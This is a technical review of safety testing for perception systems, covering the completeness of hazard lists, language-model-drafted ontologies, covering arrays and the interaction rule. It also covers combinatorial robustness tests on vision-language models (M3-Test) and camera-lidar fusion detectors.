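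STPA is one of several sources for such lists. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers an STPA study of lane keeping, as well as work that derives scenarios from use cases, foreseeable misuse and sensor limits.

### Complete categories and open lists

Harper and Caleb-Solly admit that the original ESHA categories lack "any objective proof of completeness". They plan to provide this proof with a three-level ontology. The foundational level covers the most basic types of thing, the domain level covers a field such as road traffic, and the application level covers one kind of system, such as driverless cars. They found no existing foundational ontology with all the properties they wanted, so they chose an existing one and proposed changes to it.

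One change comes from the philosopher Eddy Zemach, who classified things by whether they are bounded in space and whether they are bounded in time. The four resulting types cover everything by definition, as does any list that includes an "other" category.

However, the proof does little for a hazard analysis, because knowing that a guide dog has bounds in space does not make an analyst more likely to think of guide dogs. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to complete the foundational level but think that incompleteness may "creep in" from the domain level onwards. A team can list junctions, bends and straight sections, but not every road that someone could build from them. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues likewise call the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite and say that nobody can cover them all manually.

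A broad category can cover an input deviation without bringing it to mind. The moon that a Tesla mistook for an amber traffic light would fit under "environmental conditions", but few people would think of it from that name. If a team writes "none" beside "other features", a reader cannot tell from the worksheet how long the team searched.

The ESHA categories also depend on the robot's sensors. Dogramadzi and colleagues claim the categories cover the whole environment "perceived by the robot through its sensors". A laser scanner may not detect a glass door, so analysts who considered only what the robot perceives could miss an obvious hazard. The care-home list does include full-height windows and mirrors, presumably because the student knew that buildings contain them.

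Harper and Caleb-Solly's best argument for an ontology is that it shows analysts where their list is incomplete, which they describe as turning "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". If a team lists many kinds of furniture but no animals, a reviewer can see the gap and ask about pets. This improves on an unstructured list, but it works best for categories that are empty or nearly empty. The care-home list names residents, visitors, cleaners, medical staff and children, and a reviewer could not tell from it whether someone is missing.

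Recorded driving could help engineers find gaps in the list. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the six layers with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of test scenarios. It also proposes, as future work, labelling a fleet's driving logs with the same behaviours and conditions to measure how much of the taxonomy the logs cover. Engineers could also look for stretches of driving that fit no label, which would point to something the taxonomy lacks.

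### Lists drafted by language models

Language models could fill in the lower levels of an ontology much faster than people can. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose having language models carry out parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. They expect this to save time and reduce the need for experienced safety engineers, but these are predictions from a position paper.

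In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Ontology Generation*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) tested how well two language models draft ontologies from 95 competency questions in six fields. A competency question is one that the finished ontology must be able to answer, such as "Which objects can hide a pedestrian?" Both models performed about equally well in every field.

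*CQ4OE* (2026) breaks down such results in more detail for nine models. It reports each model's precision (the share of its proposed terms that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected terms that it found). It also measures how many terms the model supplied of those needed for each question.

High recall in these tests would be encouraging, but people wrote the questions in advance. If nobody asks what a wet road reflects, a model can score perfectly without mentioning reflections, and the questions nobody thought of are the main concern in a hazard analysis.

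*SAFARI* (2026) is closer to actual safety work. It tests several leading language models on real hazard analyses from the car industry. The models reason about hazards in open-ended tasks and rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and how well people could avoid it. According to *SAFARI*, most earlier studies focused on single cases or systems. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, similarly finds that researchers tested many of the tools on limited examples, with too little evidence that the results are repeatable or useful to experts. It is therefore still unclear what share of an expert team's triggering conditions a language model would find.

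A simulator can at least test the suggestions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a generated scenario as a triggering condition only if the simulated system violates a safety constraint during the run. This filters out suggestions that sound plausible but cause no failure. The framework describes the world as a set of discrete positions, which suits conditions such as hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages. Positions alone could not represent low sun, because it does not move any object.

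Simulation cannot reveal conditions that neither the model nor the experts proposed, but comparing their lists could give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose experts list 60 conditions and a model lists 50, with 40 on both lists. The model's recall is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the two lists together contain 70 conditions. If the lists are independent and every condition is equally easy to think of, the total is about 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, so about five conditions are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice.

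The estimate would probably be too low. Language models are trained on published text, which may include the standards and checklists that the experts use, and some conditions are obvious to everyone. Both increase the overlap between the lists, which makes them look more complete than they are.

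## Covering combinations of semantic parameters: theory and experiments

Whether experts or a language model draw up the list of conditions, someone still has to decide which combinations to examine. In the earlier example, the car stopped in time with only a wet road or only low sun, but hit the pedestrian when both were present. Software engineers use combinatorial testing to find such cases. They choose a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, occurs at least once, rather than testing every combination of all the parameters.

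### A covering array with five tests

Such a set of tests is a covering array. For *k* parameters with *v* possible values each, a covering array of strength *t* is a table with one column for each parameter and one row for each test. In any *t* columns, each of the *v*^*t* combinations of values appears in at least one row.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a covering array of strength 2 for four on-off parameters. The table below uses the same pattern of ones and zeros, with driving conditions as the parameters.

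| Test | Rain | Darkness | Dirty lens | Pedestrian in black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations (both present, neither present, only the first, or only the second), which makes 24. Five tests can cover all 24 because each test covers six of them at once. Testing every combination of all four conditions would take 16 tests.

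Tests 2 to 5 resemble a HAZOP because each has only one deviation. Only Test 1 combines conditions. If a detector fails only in Test 1, the tester knows that some combination is dangerous but not which one, and has to run more tests, such as removing one condition at a time.

Mathematicians know exactly how many tests are needed to cover pairs of on-off parameters. *N* tests are enough for up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) parameters, where the brackets mean rounding up, so five tests cover up to four parameters and six cover up to ten.

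### Ten parameters with four values each

Suppose an analyst describes street scenes with ten parameters, such as weather, lighting and the pedestrian's pose, and gives each one four values. This gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 full combinations. The ten parameters form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of values each, or 720 value pairs. They also form 120 triples with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 value triples.

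With ten four-valued parameters, each test covers 45 of the 720 value pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives an array of 24 tests that covers every pair for twelve four-valued parameters. Deleting two of its columns leaves a 24-test array for ten.

Their results imply that 144 tests are enough to cover all triples. Twelve tests cover all triples of ten on-off parameters. An analyst can write each four-valued parameter as two on-off parameters and combine every row of one twelve-test array with every row of another, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 tests. More specialised constructions may need fewer.

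| What the tests must cover | Number of combinations | Fewest tests conceivable | Tests known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 720 | 16 | 24 |
| Every triple of values | 7,680 | 64 | 144 |
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The smallest possible size of a covering array is usually unknown. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that pairs of on-off parameters are an exception. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) settles five more cases. Testers rarely need the smallest array, though. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, an article in LogiGear Magazine, shows 13 tests that cover every combination of values for any three of ten on-off parameters, one more than necessary, but the extra test hardly matters. According to a presentation by Grömping, NIST's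 library offers 21,964 ready-made arrays, some of them substantially larger than the smallest known.

For a fixed number of values and a fixed strength, the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so adding parameters requires few extra tests. Raising the strength requires far more, because the minimum number of tests is *v*^*t*. Covering every combination of six parameters in the example would take at least 4^6 = 4,096 tests.

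### When partial coverage equals exhaustive testing

The case for covering arrays rests on the theorem that, if no failure needs more than *t* parameters to trigger it, a covering array of strength *t* reveals every fault that exhaustive testing would.

Suppose a fault appears whenever it is dark and the pedestrian wears black, whatever the values of the other eight parameters. At least one row of a strength-2 array contains both values, so the test for that row fails. The same reasoning applies to every other fault that two parameters can trigger.

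The proof assumes that the trigger causes a failure every time it occurs, whatever the other parameters are, and that the tester notices the failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) adds two conditions: the parameters must have a small number of separate values, and the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. For continuous parameters, testers have to rely on equivalence classes, and Kuhn and colleagues call the result "pseudoexhaustive".

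Both of these conditions are hard to meet in a driving scene. Rain does not divide naturally into four values, and a tracker following a pedestrian behind a parked van depends on input from a second earlier.

### Where the limit of six comes from

The required size of *t* is an empirical question. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions necessary to trigger each reported failure. For example, if a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is "high" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

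They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data management system and compared them with earlier studies. One of these covered medical devices recalled because of software faults. In only three of the 109 recalls did the fault need more than two conditions to trigger it, and the most complex needed four, so testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. Another study covered early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

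The often-quoted limit of six therefore comes from a browser and a server. Six may be too high even for those two programs, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary whenever a report left its necessity unclear. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that four to six parameters were enough for all the software they reviewed, and recommend testing at those strengths for critical applications.

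Later work has kept the same upper limit. Kacker and Kuhn write in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six variables. In *Our Research Program*, NIST extends the claim to "thousands of failure reports", but qualifies it as true of "all, or nearly all" of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the "interaction rule" and warns that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

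Failure reports are a biased sample of failures. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but 233 lacked enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions at once would occur rarely and be hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to end up in a report that someone could analyse. The data are therefore good evidence that many failures have simple triggers, but weaker evidence that none have complicated ones.

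The share of bugs found by testing pairs alone also varies between kinds of software. One study that Kuhn and colleagues cite tested the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that made it produce a wrong plan or fail to find one, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

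### Excluding impossible scenes

The array for ten parameters assumes that every value can occur with every other. In a street scene, some combinations, such as midnight and low sun, cannot occur. A test that contains one is useless and can also mislead. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, point out that software may run such a test and produce a result hard to tell from a genuine failure. A simulator could well render a midnight street with the sun above the rooftops, and a pedestrian missed in that image would look like any other missed pedestrian.

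Deleting the impossible tests afterwards does not work, because each test also covers other combinations. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a word processor whose font settings have 72 full combinations. Nine tests cover all pairs, but three of them switch on superscript and subscript together, which the program does not allow. One of these three is the only test that combines bold text with a blue underline colour, so deleting it would leave that valid pair untested.

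The better way is to state the constraints first and then build an array that covers every combination they permit. A tester can list forbidden combinations or write rules such as "if it is midnight, there is no low sun". For pairs of on-off parameters, Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest suite changes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Approximate methods still produce usable suites. By Wu and colleagues' count, only 32% of the papers on generating combinatorial test suites up to 2018 dealt with constraints.

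Constraints can also exclude more than their authors intended. Suppose an analyst adopts two rules:

- There is no low sun at night.
- Street lamps are off by day.

Two reasonable-sounding constraints, that street lamps are lit only at night and that there is no sun at night, together rule out any scene with both lit street lamps and low sun. Such scenes occur around sunset, when glare is often at its worst. Wu and colleagues call such a consequence an implicit constraint and note that testers usually do not know about it. The software that builds the covering array would omit these scenes without warning, and the coverage report would still show 100%.

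A soft constraint marks a combination that is possible but, in the tester's opinion, not worth testing. Plant engineers make the same judgement when they dismiss a pair of causes as double jeopardy, and it can be wrong for the same reasons. A reviewer would need to see the list of constraints along with the coverage figure.

### Applying the method to a guideword table

Covering arrays seem well suited to CV-HAZOP, which has 52 parameters whose deviations form 383,214 pairs. If each parameter is treated as either normal or deviating, the formula for two-valued parameters gives nine tests to cover all pairs of these values.

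In the standard construction, however, one of those nine tests contains all 52 deviations at once, and the other eight contain about 20 each. A camera image with 20 deviations will probably show nothing recognisable, and an engineer could not trace a failure on it to any particular pair. The method saves work by packing many combinations into each test, which suits ordinary values that a designer expects to see in any combination, but deviations are not expected to occur together in this way.

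If an analyst allowed at most five deviations per test, each test would cover at most ten pairs of deviations, so the on-off version would need at least 133 tests. With all 17 guidewords for each parameter, covering the 383,214 pairs would take at least 38,322 tests. A HAZOP team could not discuss that many scenes, although computers could simulate them.

Covering arrays therefore suit conditions within the operational design domain better than they suit faults. A car should be able to handle rain, darkness, a pedestrian in black and a parked van at once, so a test can reasonably include all four.

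### Compared with random tests

Testers could also choose each value at random, which requires no special software. In the example with ten four-valued parameters, a random test contains any particular value pair with probability 1/16. After *N* random tests, the expected share of covered pairs is:

1 − (15/16)^*N*

On average, 24 random tests would cover 79% of the 720 pairs and miss about 153, whereas the covering array of the same size misses none. Random testing needs about 102 tests before the expected number of missing pairs falls below one. For triples, it needs about 570 tests, compared with 144 for the array.

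The advantage is therefore a factor of about four in both cases. That matters a great deal if each test takes a day on a track with actors and artificial rain. If each test takes a few seconds in simulation, a tester may prefer to run more random tests, which will also include some larger combinations.

Covering more combinations is useful only if it leads to finding more faults. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of test-suite quality with the faults each suite found, using 295,624 suites for eight open-source projects. The share of value combinations a suite covers was a valid predictor of fault detection, although measures of how evenly the tests are spread generally took less computation. Larger suites tend to cover more combinations and find more faults, so comparisons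 between suites of the same size are the most informative. The projects were conventional software, and the same relationship may not hold for a camera-based detector.

### Sim-ATAV: a covering array followed by a search

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, applied covering arrays to a complete simulated car. Their tool, Sim-ATAV, renders a street scene and passes the image to a neural network that detects objects. A simple controller then brakes or steers based on the detections. The network was trained first on real road images and then on simulated ones.

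In the test scenario, the car drives along a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. Another car has stopped ahead for two people on a crossing. A jaywalking pedestrian steps out between two vehicles, crosses in front of the car, then turns round and walks back. The researchers varied 16 parameters:

| Parameter | Number of parameters | Values of each |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of another car | 5 | 5 |
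| Model of another car | 5 | 5 |
| Colour of the pedestrian's shirt or trousers | 2 | 5 |
| Fog | 1 | 2 |
| Starting position of the test car | 1 | 4 |
| Position of one parked car | 1 | 4 |
| Walking speed of the pedestrian | 1 | 4 |

These have 31.25 billion full combinations but only 2,562 value pairs, which 47 tests cover. The last three parameters are continuous, and the researchers divided each into four steps to build the array.

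They searched for "glancing" cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something, because the controller was so simple that collisions in general were easy to find. These cases mark the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and a designer can learn more from them than from a crash that no car could have avoided. The tool gives each simulation a score that is positive if the car met the safety requirement and negative if it did not, and scores closer to zero indicate cases closer to the boundary.

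Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations. The first chose all parameters at random. The second ran the 47 tests of the covering array, picked the ones that scored closest to zero, and used the other 153 simulations to randomly change the three continuous parameters. The third replaced those random changes with simulated annealing, a search that mostly moves towards better scores but occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The third strategy came closest to zero on average, and the purely random strategy did worst.

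One of their examples shows how the two stages work together. In a test from the covering array, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered round it, so a tester who recorded only collisions would have marked the test as a pass. The search then kept the colours and models fixed and varied the positions and the walking speed until the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

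The experiment supports combining the array with search, but it does not show that the array made the difference. Two hundred random simulations would cover nearly all of the 2,562 value pairs, missing about half a pair on average, so missed pairs do not explain why the purely random strategy did worse. A more likely reason is that the other two strategies concentrated on the most promising scenes. To isolate the array's contribution, the researchers could have started the same search from 47 random tests, which would cover about 88% of the pairs.

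The simulated car also relied only on a camera. Tuncali and colleagues later added lidar, radar and sensor fusion to the tool so that it could search for failures from interactions between sensors.

### Measuring the coverage of a set of images

Engineers can set every parameter of a simulated image before they create it, but they have to label photographs after they are taken and then look for missing combinations.

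*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a measure of how well a dataset covers combinations of conditions. Experts first name conditions such as weather and road type and divide each into classes. A dataset has full *k*-projection coverage if, for any *k* conditions, it contains enough images of every combination of their classes. If one image of each combination is enough, the requirement is the same as for a covering array of strength *t* = *k*. Experts can give classes different weights, so that important combinations need more images.

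The weights address a weakness of covering arrays for learned models, which may fail on some images of a combination and succeed on others. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians who wear black at night. One image of that combination has a 10% chance of showing a miss. A 95% chance of seeing at least one miss requires 29 independent images, because 1 − 0.9^29 is about 0.95. Requiring 29 images for every value pair in the ten-parameter example would take at least 464 images. Using 29 different images for each of the array's 24 tests would take 696, still far fewer than a million.

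Cheng and colleagues also built a prototype that proposes test cases for a visual object detector. The prototype shows that the calculation is feasible, but not how many detection failures the proposed cases would reveal.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) take a similar approach in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets*. They describe the environment in a domain model, derive combinations from it, and use these to design test sets and identify which images to collect next. They tried this on an internal project and two public datasets. A list of missing combinations is probably more useful to a development team than a single coverage percentage, because the team can use it to plan the next round of recording.

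Finding images that show the missing combinations can be slow. The WildDash team rated ten hazards at three levels each in 141 traffic images. Ten hazards at three levels give 405 possible pairs of levels for two different hazards. Twenty-four well-chosen images could cover them all, because a 24-row covering array for ten four-level parameters also works for three levels. But the team had to choose from existing dashboard-camera footage. If 2% of available frames show heavy rain, 1% show severe lens distortion, and the two are independent, one frame in 5,000 shows both. Rendering the scene avoids this search, but the detector may respond differently to rendered rain than to real rain.

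Labels can also be wrong or vague. If two people disagree about whether an image shows "low" or "high" underexposure, they will also disagree about which pairs the dataset covers. A simulator records the exact value it used, although someone still has to choose the threshold between "low" and "high".

### Whether learned models fail on few parameters

The data behind the interaction rule come from conventional programs, where failures often have simple triggers because programmers write simple conditions. A line of code might check whether the altitude is zero and the volume is below some limit, and a fault in that line causes a failure only when both conditions hold. A neural network calculates its answer from all the pixels at once, without such lines of code.

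A simple model shows how this could make the theorem inapplicable. Suppose a detector has 90% confidence in good conditions and reports a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 57%. Each of ten parameters has one bad value that lowers the confidence by 5 percentage points. Six bad values lower it to 60%, so the detector still succeeds, but a seventh lowers it to 55% and the detector fails. Every failure therefore involves at least seven parameters, more than the interaction rule allows.

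An array of strength 6 would include a row with seven bad values only by chance. If testers choose each parameter's value at random from four, about one test in 285 contains seven or more bad values, so a suite of 24 random tests has about an 8% chance of including one. In this model, adding one test with all ten bad values solves the problem, but only if every bad value pushes the confidence in the same direction. The WildDash results give some reason to doubt this, since the network there scored higher on some images with a hazard than on images without it.

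Other failures involve none of the named parameters. A test set with one image for each of the 1,048,576 full combinations could still miss an adversarial perturbation. Higher strength also does not help with a feature missing from the table, such as the life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus.

We can also expect some failures to have simple triggers. Tuncali and colleagues suspected that detectors might be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties because of their training data or structure. Their later scenes with blue and white cars, described earlier, fit this suspicion. The white car in the rear-end collision is another case that a tester can describe in a few words.

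Gaps in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, however. A training set of 100,000 images leaves at least 90% of the million full combinations without an example. A detector that failed on every combination missing from its training set would be useless on the road. Detectors work because they generalise from the combinations in their training data to others, and testers need to find where this generalisation stops.

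Engineers could measure this in a simulator much as Kuhn and colleagues did with failure reports. For each failed scene, they would reset one parameter at a time to a harmless value and check whether the detector still fails. The parameters whose reset ends the failure would form its trigger. Engineers would have to repeat each check with slightly different images to rule out chance. If thousands of failures had triggers of three parameters or fewer, an array of strength 3 or 4 would be well justified for that detector. If many triggers included seven or eight parameters, or if failures came and went while every parameter stayed the same, engineers could infer little about the remaining failures from coverage of pairs and triples.

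Kuhn and colleagues recommend choosing the strength from the failure history of similar software. If no failure in a long history has needed more than four parameters to trigger it, they suggest testing combinations of five. Such a history is harder to use for a learned detector, because retraining can change its behaviour even on scenes absent from the new training data. Engineers would probably have to measure again, for each major version, how many parameters it takes to trigger a failure.

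## Experiments on text, images with text, and fused sensors

Testers need parameters for the columns of a covering array. Zendel and colleagues found theirs by following light from source to camera, but no physical process links a sentence to its meaning. "Not" reverses an instruction because English speakers use it that way, and no measurement of the text would reveal this. Engineers can trace how text reaches a model and find that people hit the wrong keys, speech recognisers output the wrong words, and scanning software reads the letter O as a zero. This gives them a short list of deviations in spelling, but not in meaning.

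### A table of language capabilities

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used capabilities instead of physical parameters. A capability is something a model must be able to do with language, such as understanding the vocabulary of its task. Their method, CheckList, is a table with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types:

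- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction.

The row below is for vocabulary and parts of speech, with invented examples for a model that rates restaurant reviews.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
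|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "The food was delicious" gets a positive rating | Replacing "meal" with "dinner" leaves the rating unchanged | Adding "The waiter was rude" lowers the rating |

Like a HAZOP table, the table has empty cells that remind the tester to think of something to fill them. But a guideword suggests a deviation, whereas CheckList's columns specify how the model should respond to one. The tester still has to think of the deviation itself, such as changing "meal" to "dinner". CheckList therefore helps more with the design intent than with the deviations.

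*Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) reports that, in user studies, CheckList found new bugs that developers can act on in several language tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues called their list of capabilities a starting point and expected users to add capabilities for their own task.

Others have since done so. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists a version for hate-speech detectors, an application to clinical models, and M2C, which adds tests for linguistic features across 12 types of language. A list written for one language can easily omit something that another language's grammar requires.

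Automation has mostly addressed the labour of writing tests. CheckList's users must write new test templates by hand for each new requirement, so *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* presents a tool that generates tests automatically. *AutoTestForge* also automates test generation and covers fairness as well as robustness. However, more tests in each cell of CheckList's matrix do not by themselves reveal a missing row.

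The number of tests CheckList can generate from a sentence depends on the sentence's structure and how many numbers and names it contains. For example, it can change more in "Flight 12 leaves Oslo at nine" than in "The flight was late". The parameters of a text can therefore differ from one input to the next, whereas a pipe always has a pressure.

### Changing the picture and the question together

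Spelling errors and image defects both come in a few familiar kinds, so researchers can test them in combination. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, did this for visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it. They used five kinds of change for each:

| Changes to the picture | Changes to the question |
|---|---|
| Blur | Typing errors |
| Noise | Neighbouring keys |
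| JPEG compression | Characters that scanning software confuses |
| Brightness | Spaces and punctuation |
| Contrast | Capital letters |

Each kind has four strengths, which gives 20 altered pictures, 20 altered questions and 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. With the unaltered input, that makes 441 versions of each question. Wan and Wang ran every version of 1,500 questions on four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and collected 2,646,000 answers.

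Wan and Wang could use this complete library to evaluate any smaller test suite. They could look up which questions would have passed the suite, then check how those questions did on the combinations it left out.

The edits were designed to preserve the meaning of each question and never changed digits, negations, question words or words shorter than four characters. Two people checked 300 edited questions and judged that all had kept their meaning.

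In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few confused characters. When both changes were present, it answered "brown".

The table includes only questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change.

| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Share of their combinations that failed | Questions with at least one failed combination |
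|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

Single tests usually predict the result of a particular combination, since about 99% or more of the combinations passed, but they are a poor guide to whether any dangerous combination exists, which is what a HAZOP team wants to know. A team that cleared a question after 40 successful single tests would have been wrong at least a fifth of the time.

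The failures are concentrated in certain questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, 71% of questions had no failed combinations, and the others had about seven each. If the failed combinations had been spread at random, about 13% of questions would have had none.

Most of these failures were repeatable. Wan and Wang reran all the joint failures of the two Qwen models, about 1,100 for each, and roughly 90% failed again. When they reran the matching successes, fewer than 1% failed.

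Grading is a weaker point because another Qwen model judged the answers that did not exactly match a reference. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failed combination, where a single grading error would matter most, and upheld 57 of them.

### What the shorter test suites missed

Engineers short of time might test only the strongest changes. Wan and Wang tried this with a suite of 25 tests, one for each pairing of a picture change with a question change, both at full strength. A larger suite used the 100 combinations in which both changes have the same strength. The table shows how many questions with a joint failure each suite missed.

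| Model | Missed by the 25 strongest combinations | Missed by the 100 equal-strength combinations |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41 of 89 (46%) | 24 of 89 (27%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42 of 117 (36%) | 19 of 117 (16%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63 of 155 (41%) | 34 of 155 (22%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 63 of 170 (37%) | 37 of 170 (22%) |

Among the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed on a weaker one. When plant engineers apply the guideword "more", they can usually assume that a vessel that withstands a pressure of 20 bar will also withstand 15. However, a model that copes with strong blur and many typing errors may still fail with less of either.

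Part of the reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger setting may misspell different words, or darken a picture that a weaker setting brightened. Some of the missed failures may therefore depend on which words were misspelled rather than how many.

The complete library also covers only ten kinds of change. Qwen2.5-VL had a joint failure on an average of 16% of questions when the library had three kinds of change for the picture and three for the question, compared with 29% with all ten. An eleventh kind would probably reveal more joint failures.

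The results also change when engineers replace a model. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions. Qwen3-VL, which is newer and more accurate overall, failed at least one version of 78 of those questions (20%). For 36 of the 78, it answered correctly on the original and on every version with only one change, but failed on a combination of changes.

### Two ways to count the parameters

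The size of a covering array of strength 2 depends on what the testers count as a parameter. If they treat the altered picture and the altered question as two parameters with 20 values each, the array must contain all 400 combinations.

Testers could also use four parameters: the kind and strength of the picture change, and the kind and strength of the question change. They would then need only 25 tests. Both suites cover every pair of parameter values, but the smaller one contains only 6% of the combinations.

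The smaller array guarantees one test with both blur and confused characters, but not at any particular strengths. For the question that Qwen2.5-VL answered with "brown", four of the 16 combinations of strengths failed. If each combination is equally likely to be in the array, the array has a one-in-four chance of revealing the failure.

The same choice affects how many parameters a failure appears to involve. A failure that occurs only with slight blur and a moderate number of confused characters involves two parameters under the first description and four under the second. Kuhn and colleagues found that software failures rarely involve more than a few parameters, but this may not hold for a new set of parameters and needs to be checked.

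Wan and Wang compared several methods for choosing 25 combinations. The table gives the share of questions with a joint failure that each method found. The figures for covering arrays are averages over 64 arrays.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array with four parameters | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
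| Combinations that most often failed in the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Testing the strongest changes first beat even the best of the 64 arrays for all four models. An array must also include mild changes, which cause fewer failures. The last method did best, and Wan and Wang tested it on pictures they had not used to rank the combinations. But it needs complete results from other models, which would take about 330,000 to 420,000 queries to collect from scratch.

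### Damaging the camera and the lidar

When a car fuses a camera and a lidar, a test that damages only one of them mainly measures how well the other compensates.

A simple calculation shows why such tests can mislead. Suppose each sensor independently misses 10% of pedestrians, and the car misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do.

| Condition | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Car misses |
|---|---|---|---|
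| Both healthy | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Camera damaged | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Lidar damaged | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both damaged | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each fault alone adds four percentage points, so someone who added the two effects would expect the car to miss 9% of pedestrians, not 25%.

The first benchmarks for such faults did not allow this comparison. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five detectors under ten simulated faults. Fog, snow and motion blur always affected both sensors, while other faults, such as darkness or missing lidar beams, affected only one. They matched the severity of fog, so that a visibility of 50 metres applied to both the camera and the lidar. When deviations have a common cause, as Molloy and McDermid warned they often would, a team can treat "less visibility" as one deviation of the environment instead of pairing two sensor faults.

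In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested camera faults and lidar faults separately and in six pairings. Losing some camera views or some lidar echoes had little effect on object detectors, but when both faults occurred together, performance dropped substantially. Both faults would have appeared minor in a table of single deviations.

In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors, including their own, with heavy fog, snow and motion blur applied to the lidar alone, the camera alone and both. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. The detectors scored between 65 and 70 on undamaged data. The table shows the average number of points the detectors lost, calculated from the published scores.

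| Damage | Lidar only | Camera only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 6.7 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Snow | 4.9 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 19.9 |

Adding the two single losses gives a fair estimate of the joint loss here. The joint loss exceeded the sum in 16 of the 21 cases, but by at most 4.9 points. In the other five, it was up to 2.5 points smaller. Using only the worse of the two single losses would have predicted an average drop of about 9 points, while the actual average was nearly 15.

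These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Heavy fog leaves each sensor with some useful data and lowers the score even when it affects only one of them, so testing one sensor at a time already reveals a weakness. If the working sensor compensates almost completely for the failed one, the losses from single failures are close to zero and so is their sum, no matter how far the score drops when both sensors fail.

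The average score can also hide the most dangerous cases. Two detectors may each lose 15 points, one by missing distant parked cars and the other by missing nearby pedestrians. All three studies simulated the damage on recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and real snow may affect the two sensors differently.

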